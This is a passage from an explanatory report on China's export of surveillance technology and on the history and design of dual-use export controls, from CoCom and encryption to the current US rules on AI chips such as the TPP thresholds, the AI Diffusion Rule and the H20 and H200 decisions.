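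In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring rose after Huawei projects, each by 20–25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online content rose by about 10% of the gap. Most of the effects grew over time, and after ten years the increase in shutdowns had reached about 35%. In democracies there was no clear effect, and the estimated changes were about 3% of the gap. But where courts, civil society and the media were weak, democratic governments were more likely to shut down the internet or monitor social media after a project.

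Two other null results help rule out simpler explanations. Growth in internet and telephone access had no effect on repression, so better networks do not seem to explain the increase. Chinese aid and weapons also had no effect, which makes it less likely that the experts simply assumed the worst about any country with a large Chinese presence.

The method cannot rule out the possibility that a government decided to crack down and ordered the equipment as part of the same plan. The records are also incomplete because they cover only projects with Chinese development finance. Huawei sells most of its equipment to telephone companies that do not need such loans, so some of the comparison countries probably had Huawei networks too. Most importantly, the projects were mainly telecommunications networks and the outcomes concern the internet, so the study is better evidence about Huawei networks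 than about facial recognition.

An Africa-only version of the research, *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, also found more surveillance and targeted repression in autocracies, which received 81% of Huawei transfers to the continent. It found a possible small fall in human rights abuses in Africa's democracies. A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), uses data on protests in recipient countries to argue that existing research substantially overstates China's export of digital repression.

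### Uganda, Zambia and Venezuela

Uganda is the best-known case. In 2018 its security services installed spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei engineers working in the same office as the police then helped them read Wine's encrypted messages and track his location. Huawei denied the allegations. Also in 2019, Uganda ordered a facial recognition system from Huawei for $126 million. But the government had passed a law allowing it to monitor private communications in 2010, well before the cameras arrived in Kampala, so Huawei is unlikely to have prompted its interest in surveillance.

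The same investigation described similar events in Zambia, an electoral democracy with weaker institutions than most. Huawei engineers reportedly helped the security forces intercept journalists' messages and locate the journalists, and the police then made arrests. Zambia also borrowed $164 million from the Chinese company Poly Technologies in 2016 to buy equipment for its police, prisons and immigration service. President Edgar Lungu nevertheless lost the 2021 election.

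In Venezuela, the Chinese company ZTE helped the government create a national identity card. It supplied servers for the card's database and built the mobile payment application. The database records party membership, social media use, personal finances and whether people vote. The government appears to use it to direct benefits to supporters and monitor opponents. A former adviser told Reuters that officials had been looking for a way to control citizens when they saw the Chinese system. Here, a government that already wanted control chose the technology, although the card may still have given it a power it had lacked.

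AI played little part in any of these accounts. The governments relied on spyware, a database linked to welfare payments and the help of foreign engineers. The cases show that Chinese companies have supported repression, but they provide less evidence about what facial recognition adds to it. The police in Uganda and Zambia also seem to have depended on the supplier's staff to make their tools work.

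### Loans, upgrades and training

Loans are the clearest tie between these governments and China. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that at least $2 billion has gone into facial recognition and vehicle tracking in the 11 African countries, though much of the spending is secret and two countries had no figures. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that Nigeria alone spent more than $470 million and that soft loans typically pay for a Chinese safe-city package. The loans require the borrower to buy Chinese technology and services, according to the Institute of Development Studies report, as quoted in ADF Magazine, a US military publication. A government that replaced its cameras halfway through the repayments would be paying for both systems.

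*China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo, 2021) describes three ways African governments come to buy Chinese technology with Chinese loans. A government may choose a Chinese product and borrow from a Chinese state bank to pay for it. Or it may ask the bank for a loan, and the bank recommends a company. A company may also pitch a project to a ministry and then introduce the ministry to a lender. The last two routes leave less room for competing bids. China launched its Digital Silk Road program in 2015, but its technology lending to Africa averaged $435 million a year in 2015–2018, down from about $600 million in 2000–2014.

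Installed equipment can bring later contracts. China Observers argues that Huawei and ZTE are well placed to win network upgrades and sell additional services. This is plausible because Huawei systems often include cameras and software from other Chinese companies that are designed to work together. However, the article's evidence is trade figures. It does not follow any contract to its renewal or estimate what a city would pay to convert its archives to another company's data format. The idea that data formats lock buyers in is therefore still largely an assumption.

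Police training is even harder to interpret. Chinese agencies have police-training partnerships in at least 138 countries, more than two thirds of the members of the United Nations. That is far too many to form a bloc, and the figure does not show how many officers learned to use a particular system.

Import data suggest that China is a major supplier of surveillance technology but does not have a monopoly. In 2023, China provided 51% of Africa's surveillance technology imports, the European Union 22% and the United States no more than 5%, according to China Observers. In Southwest Asia and North Africa, China's share was 49% and the European Union's 18%. These customs figures include ordinary cameras, and they cover whole regions, so individual countries might still buy only from China or only from Europe.

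### Votes and signatures

If dependence created political loyalty, buyers should support China more often after they buy. Tugendhat and Voo provide the closest test, examining a dispute at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. In 2019 and 2020, Huawei and other Chinese organizations asked the agency to start work on "New IP", a new set of basic rules for moving data across the internet. The United States, Britain and other Western European countries objected, and critics warned of more centralized control. In July 2020, ten African countries submitted a joint statement supporting the proposal.

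Tugendhat and Voo compared the signatories with a list of 90 Chinese technology loans to Africa, which covered telecommunications, data centers and some video surveillance. They found very little relationship between borrowing and signing. Eight of the ten signatories had received loans, but most borrowers did not sign, including Ethiopia, the largest borrower with more than $3.5 billion.

The paper's data are consistent with a weak link between borrowing and signing, however. About a quarter of the 30 or so borrowers it names signed, compared with fewer than one in ten of the other African countries. Ten signatories are too few to establish much, and how a single country is classified affects the comparison. Côte d'Ivoire, which signed, had received no loans according to the paper's text, but the charts include it among the borrowers.

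Even a stronger association would not show that loans led to support. Poorer countries vote with China more often at the United Nations and are also more likely to receive Huawei projects, perhaps because the equipment is cheap. Carter and Carter found that countries already receiving Chinese aid were more likely to get Huawei projects, so close relations with China may come before the purchase. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of buying surveillance AI on how a government later votes or which agreements it signs.

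Signing an agreement to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure program is a poor measure of a country's loyalty. Several African countries received technology loans without signing one. The program's memoranda that researchers have collected were all non-binding and typically lasted five years. Tugendhat and Voo found only one that mentioned the Digital Silk Road, and it was with the Australian state of Victoria.

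### Buyers' own reasons

Many researchers therefore start from the buyer's needs. African governments choose Chinese systems because they are available and affordable and promise to help with crime and poor infrastructure, according to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023). Huawei's telecommunications equipment can cost up to 30% less than its competitors', partly thanks to Chinese subsidies. FPRI's *Don't Blame China for the Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) predicts that African states will keep importing advanced technology from both Western and Eastern companies, because their own technology industries lack investment. It urges them to avoid becoming proxies for either side.

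DFRLab also warns against romanticizing this freedom of choice. A government that can afford only the system that comes with a loan has made a choice, but a narrow one. This constraint differs from the one in the sorting hypothesis because it exists before the purchase and comes from a lack of money. A cheaper or better-financed offer from another country could remove it, unless the first system is too expensive to replace.

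## Have controls on dual-use technology worked before?

Whether an export control has worked depends on what the government wanted from it. The aim may be to keep a rival from getting a capability, or to make getting it slower or more expensive. The aim may also be to express disapproval of a buyer's conduct, which a control does as soon as it is announced, even if the buyer loses nothing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* warns that asking only whether controls work leaves out their effects on domestic and foreign politics. Those effects matter here because a control that fails to hold back a rival can still divide allies.

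### Four conditions for success

A buyer that cannot get a license will look for another seller, so export controls can deny or delay access to a technology only if it has few other suppliers. If those suppliers are in several countries, their governments must agree to refuse the same sales, or the buyer will go to the country with the loosest rules. The buyer may also use a middleman, so officials need to be able to track the goods after the sale. The buyer may also learn to make the goods itself. Controls can slow this but seldom prevent it, so the country imposing them needs to use the time gained, for example to develop the next generation of the technology.

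Raising a rival's costs is easier than denying it the technology, because a control that fails to keep a machine out still raises costs if the rival has to pay smugglers twice the normal price. Expressing disapproval requires none of the four conditions.

### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan never signed a treaty, but they met in Paris to agree on lists of banned technology, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

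The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite CoCom. The controls may have delayed Soviet technology, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) collects estimates that are hard to reconcile. In 1978, the official who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years. The department later used a Soviet defector's documents to calculate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Neither estimate shows how large the lead would have been without controls.

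Much of the technology that leaked to the Soviet Union was stolen. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. But CoCom's members also weakened the embargo. During the détente of the 1970s, they requested thousands of exceptions a year. The United States allowed one of its companies to sell precision grinding machines that probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies for tighter limits, even on ordinary personal computers.

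The best-known breach of CoCom's controls involved the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg. In 1981, Toshiba agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for milling ship propellers for $17.4 million. Each was two stories high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could cut along nine axes at once, according to King's College London. Toshiba told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler model that CoCom allowed and were meant for a civilian plant. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls, and the machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad that made propellers for submarines. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

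The military damage is uncertain. US officials first said that the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, but later gave conflicting accounts of whether the propellers had improved before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Toshiba argued that a French company might have sold such machines first. US government sources replied that the submarines had become silent only after the Toshiba sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Developing sensors that could detect the new propellers would cost $1 billion, nearly 60 times the price of the machines, according to an estimate in Tech Monitor. If that is even roughly right, a single breach can cost far more than the sale is worth to the company.

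The Soviet economy limited what the country could do with the technology it obtained. Factory managers risked missing their quotas if they took time to learn new equipment. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1975 survey which found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. The article also notes that Soviet diplomats lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests that the controls hurt the Soviet Union. CoCom probably did cause some delay, but Soviet central planning contributed to it.

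AI chips resemble the goods CoCom controlled in that the United States and its allies control the key technology, but the other conditions are less favorable. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones were at absorbing foreign technology. And no equivalent of CoCom sets a common date for new restrictions, so after Washington announced its chip controls, Chinese companies stockpiled equipment until other governments followed.

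Experts disagree about whether officials can track chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating chips like enriched uranium because, unlike algorithms, they are physical objects that can be located and guarded. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current controls assume a chip's user can be checked after its sale, yet provide no way to do so. The Toshiba case supports the second view. Officials failed to stop four 220-tonne machines because they relied on a false description, and thousands of chips are far easier to hide.

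### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

Communications satellites are mostly civilian goods, but the rockets that launch them share technology with ballistic missiles. For most of the period after 1976, the United States controlled commercial satellites as weapons under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It moved them to the Commerce Department's looser dual-use rules in 1996, but Congress passed a law in 1998 that returned them to ITAR the following year. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) traces this reversal to the failure of two Chinese rockets carrying American satellites. The US companies Hughes and Loral allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the causes, and members of Congress feared that this advice would improve Chinese missiles.

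The US share of the market then fell. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) measured the decline in three ways.

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Those launched to geosynchronous orbit | 72% | 66% | 62% |

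The "before" period is 1996–1998 for revenue and 1994–1998 for launches. The American share fell 21 percentage points in the first row but only 10 in the last. The middle row includes large groups of US-built satellites in low orbits, which raised that share in the 1990s. The laboratory considers geosynchronous satellites, which orbit in step with the Earth's rotation, a better test of competitiveness because they require more investment.

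In the laboratory's survey, companies, which had an interest in looser rules, attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to ITAR. The government had refused fewer than 1% of their license applications, so the losses came mainly from slow processing. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a control has little effect. The losses equaled about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total sales.

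European manufacturers turned the American rules into a selling point. A satellite built in France needed US permission to fly on a Chinese rocket if it contained controlled American parts. In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, meaning one without such parts. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. The *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, reports that 128 organizations said controls had helped create foreign competitors. One said that allied customers treated it as "the supplier of last choice."

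Hoffner argues that this account blames ITAR too much. The US share of manufacturing revenue had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so much of the revenue from 1996–1998 came from satellites ordered under the older ITAR controls. The drop after 1999 also coincided with the dot-com collapse, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. The first ITAR-free satellite was launched in April 2005, so it could have contributed to Alcatel's rise by 2004 only if that figure counts orders.

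The "ITAR-free" label was also partly false. The State Department found that the best-selling ITAR-free satellite model contained American parts whose suppliers had not obtained licenses. By 2013 its maker, by then called Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the product line. The United States moved commercial satellites back to the dual-use rules in 2014 but kept the ban on sending them to China.

The controls probably cost American companies some sales, though fewer than the fall from 63% to 42% suggests. Their effect on China's missile and space programs, the reason for imposing them, is much less clear. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that satellite controls reduced American market share without affecting opponents' capabilities. Hoffner treats the effect on China as an open question.

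The satellite case also complicates the idea that controls sort countries into two camps. The main commercial beneficiaries were in Europe, among US allies, and the controls gave those allies a reason to buy fewer American parts. AI chip controls could have a similar effect because they also reach foreign products that rely on American technology. The comparison is weaker on alternative suppliers because Europe already had companies that could build a complete satellite, while the most advanced chips depend on one company's machines.

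### Encryption controls and their relaxation

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States long classified it as a munition, so exporters needed a separate license for each customer. A determined eavesdropper can try every possible key, and the number of keys depends on their length in bits:

number of possible keys = 2^(key length)

In 1992, the US government agreed to streamline export approval for certain encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 65,000 times as long, or more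 than 5,000 years.

The rules also weakened security inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and maintaining separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive, so many sold the weaker export version everywhere. Diffie and Landau argue that limiting encryption at home had become one of the policy's purposes, because the government could not easily have passed a domestic law against strong encryption.

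By the late 1990s, foreign buyers had plenty of alternatives to American encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard. The survey had funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, which opposed the controls, and it did not measure how many people used the products. One example it gives of commercial damage is Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers had, and won half the European market for internet banking software.

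The U.S. government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages. It loosened controls on 56-bit products in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, and announced in September 1999 that key length would no longer be a major factor. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* set out the new rules in January 2000. Companies could export any encryption product to foreign businesses and individuals without a license, usually after a one-time review. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments.

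Diffie and Landau attribute the change to several pressures. Online commerce created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. Programmers around the world were sharing source code, so there was often no single manufacturer to regulate. When the government investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, MIT Press published the program's code as a book in an easily scanned typeface, and officials did not try to stop it. In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled that publishing encryption code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

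Congress was also close to loosening the controls itself. Five House committees had passed a bill to do so by 1999, and the administration changed the rules to avoid losing its authority. The Defense Department wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would need strong encryption. European governments lifted controls among themselves and close partners in June 2000, which was too late to explain the January rules but prompted the United States to loosen its controls again in July.

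*Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that the encryption controls failed. Diffie and Landau, who opposed them, judge that they prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of the controls' fifty years. The two judgments are compatible if they refer to different periods. The controls worked while governments were almost the only customers and few companies made the equipment, but stopped working once the product was software that anyone could copy.

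Encryption therefore has more in common with open-weight models, which are as hard to recall as PGP was, than with AI chips. A chip can't be copied over the internet, and few countries can build the factories needed to make one. But while a skilled programmer could write an encryption program on a home computer, training a leading AI model takes a large data center, so controls on chips can still affect who develops the next leading model.

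### Wassenaar and the control of surveillance tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 participating countries, including Russia, keep a common list of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has obstructed updates to the list. China, the largest exporter of surveillance AI, is not a member. The arrangement therefore lacks the agreement among suppliers and the membership that controls on this technology would need to succeed.

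In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance tool to its control list: "intrusion software", which secretly extracts data from a phone or computer, and equipment for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic. Neither category covers ordinary facial recognition cameras. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule on intrusion software in 2015, security researchers objected that it would also restrict the tools they used to find and report software flaws. Members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the United States did not issue its own rule until 2021. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites the controls on network security tools and encryption as a warning about poorly designed export controls.

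### The EU's rule on unlisted surveillance items

Article 5 of the European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation extends export controls to cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's list of controlled goods. An exporter needs a license if national authorities warn that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers this risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license.

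The clause's definition covers only goods "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems, in the wording quoted by Respectus' *EU*. Human Rights Watch (2021) listed biometric surveillance among the technologies the regulation covers. But a camera on a pole is hardly covert, and a seller can argue it was designed to monitor traffic or deter crime. The clause therefore fits spyware better than it fits the safe-city systems that make up much of the trade in surveillance AI.

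The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the latest licensing figures, for 2024. Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, granted 293 licenses and refused 13. In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20, so refusals fell from 5.7% of these decisions to 4.2%. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, 233 of the 2024 applications were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. These three categories make up 93% of applications, so the figures offer little evidence about facial recognition.

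As the satellite case showed, a refusal rate can be low because companies never attempt some sales. The destination of approved goods matters more. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the EU had failed to stop member states from exporting surveillance technology to governments known to spy on activists and journalists. For example, Quartz (2026) reported that Polish records show at least one company sent interception technology to Rwanda in 2023. A month later, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Bulgaria had licensed surveillance exports between 2018 and 2023 to countries likely to use them for repression. Part of that period predates the 2021 regulation, but the later licenses show that the practice continued after the regulation was adopted.

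The Commission replied that it "attaches great importance" to the issue, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026). It had published guidelines in October 2024 to help exporters check their customers, and it scheduled an evaluation of the regulation to begin in September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

### The blacklisting of Chinese surveillance companies

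The United States instead restricted sales to named buyers. In October 2019, it added 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public security bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Officials would normally refuse American suppliers a license to sell them most items.

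The listing restricted only what these companies could buy, so Hikvision could still export cameras to any country that would accept them. Its annual reports show that revenue rose roughly 60%, from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024, while net profit slipped from 12.4 billion to 12.0 billion. The controls may have reduced profit by making components more expensive, but Chinese local governments were also short of money, and the company's accounts don't show how much each factor mattered. SenseTime's revenue grew from 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to 3.8 billion in 2024. By then the company had shifted much of its business from city surveillance to generative AI.

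These results suggest that the listing did not cripple either company, though both might have grown faster without it. They do not show whether it reduced surveillance in Xinjiang. Many countries make camera components, and most cameras do not need the most advanced chips, so the condition of few alternative suppliers was largely unmet. The listing did, however, express disapproval clearly and publicly.

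License decisions are harder to follow because US law generally keeps them confidential. The best-known figures concern Huawei, which the United States added to the Entity List in May 2019 over alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran, not over surveillance. A congressional committee released documents in 2021 showing that officials had approved 113 licenses, worth about $61 billion, for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Actual sales were probably lower, since licenses often go unused, but the listing was clearly not a complete ban.

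In December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative to align other countries' policies. About two dozen governments endorsed its code of conduct in 2023. They promised to consider human rights when deciding on exports of surveillance tools, but the code is voluntary and does not require anyone to refuse a sale. China, the largest supplier, did not join, so a government refused by a signatory could still buy from China.

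AI chip controls also use the Entity List and share one of its weaknesses. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites US officials who say that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may need years to expose it. However, developers of advanced AI have far fewer substitutes for the best chips than surveillance companies have for camera components. A surveillance company cut off from one American component can often redesign its camera around another.

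## Which chips, computing services and models does the United States restrict?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which AI technology needs an export license. It controls chips above set performance levels and the machines that make them. Since November 2026 it has also restricted chip shipments to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It issued a control on AI models in January 2025 but never enforced it and has now withdrawn it. The rules mainly target China, but they also treat some third countries, including some US allies, worse than others.

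### Measuring a chip

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts both on the same scale. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its 8-bit speed is 624 trillion operations a second, and 624 × 8 gives the same result. When the results differ, the highest one counts. The A100 is just above the main threshold of 4,800.

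A manufacturer could easily avoid a threshold on TPP alone by selling several small chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to link together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. The strictest control covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second band covers less powerful data-center chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

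The table applies these tests to three Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Strictest control |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both bands |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Strictest control |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the second band would have covered it. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP on the same area of silicon.

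TPP measures arithmetic and leaves out memory. A chip running a trained model to answer users' questions often spends much of its time waiting for data, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes a second between memory and processor, more than the standard version of Nvidia's much more powerful H100. It was therefore better at running models than its TPP suggested, which later became a reason to restrict it.

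### Reaching goods made abroad

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips at its factories in Taiwan, and they may go straight to a buyer in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law can still apply to the shipment through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on American equipment. TSMC uses American technology, software and equipment.

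The rule can also cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes, even if no American company is a party to the sale. Factory owners have a strong reason to comply because every leading chip factory needs American tools, an example of the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described. Washington can therefore restrict foreign companies' exports whether or not their own governments have passed a similar law.

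### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS introduced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment used to make them. They also barred Americans without a license from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. At this stage, a chip was restricted only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same processing power but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no license.

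A year later, BIS's update under the same title (2023) dropped the communication test and introduced performance density as a measure. This extended the controls to the A800 and its successor, the H800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes other changes, including an exemption for consumer chips and a notification procedure for some chips just below the main threshold.

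In its 2023 update, BIS also required licenses for chip sales to more than 40 additional countries, partly to keep chips from reaching China through them. These included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both US security partners with large plans for data centers. Sales to India, Singapore, Malaysia and most of Europe still needed no license, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license.

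### Chipmaking tools and the allies that make them

The United States could not restrict chipmaking tools effectively on its own because most of the important ones come from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government had already withheld those machines from China. After talks with Washington in early 2023, it began requiring licenses for many of ASML's less advanced models that September. Japan introduced licensing for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. Its rules do not name China, but they exclude it from the 42 friendly destinations that get easier exports.

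The United States tightened its controls again in December 2024. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added eight entries to its control list, revised eight others and extended its jurisdiction over goods made outside the United States. One revised entry now also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. This particularly affected South Korea, whose companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's supply.

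The December rule also rewarded countries that had their own controls. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) applied American law to foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for certain Chinese factories, but exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. An ally could therefore spare its companies the American licensing requirement by restricting much the same sales itself.

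US restrictions also affect the large memory factories that the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix own in China. The United States had given both companies standing permission to bring in American equipment. At the end of 2025 it replaced this with annual approvals, so the companies can keep the factories running but depend on a new decision each year.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

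In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. The exceptions divided countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to controlled chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Largely free of individual licenses |
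| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Brazil and Saudi Arabia | National limits, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centers |
| 3 | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licenses normally refused |

The basic limit for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H200 chips at 15,832 TPP each. Small orders did not count toward the limit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies could also get approval for data centers in advance. The widest version of this approval was open only to companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. These companies had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one second-tier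 country.

The tiers did not follow existing alliances. Poland is a NATO member and Israel is one of the closest US military partners, but both were in the second tier. So were 17 of the 27 European Union members, even though they share a single market with the other ten. The rule came closer than any other US rule to formally dividing the world by access to AI chips, but it still left most countries in the middle tier.

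The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies generally did not have to comply until May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, after companies and partner governments had protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration then negotiated with individual countries. In November 2025, for example, it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips each to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

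BIS also warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a license. Most controls limit what a country can buy from the United States and its partners, but this warning made it riskier to buy from China.

The unenforced rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. It had rewritten the earlier license requirements, so companies could not be sure which of them still applied, and in particular whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that such subsidiaries did, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules. But AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, found that billions of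 dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centers used by Chinese AI companies during the delay.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Policy on direct sales to China changed several times in the same period. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 there. The chip's TPP was below the thresholds, so the order was based on its memory and communication speeds. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In July, the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

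President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation. Officials would consider each application on its merits, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

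Applicants have to meet several conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance. The total computing power of a product's shipments to China may not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and the exporter must show that Chinese orders will not cause shortages in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also have procedures to stop unauthorized remote access.

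Because chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for laboratory testing before they go to China, they are subject to the 25% tariff that Trump imposed on imports of such chips in January 2026. The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, so it falls mainly on chips bound for foreign buyers. It resembles the earlier share of revenue, but because it is charged on imports, it avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

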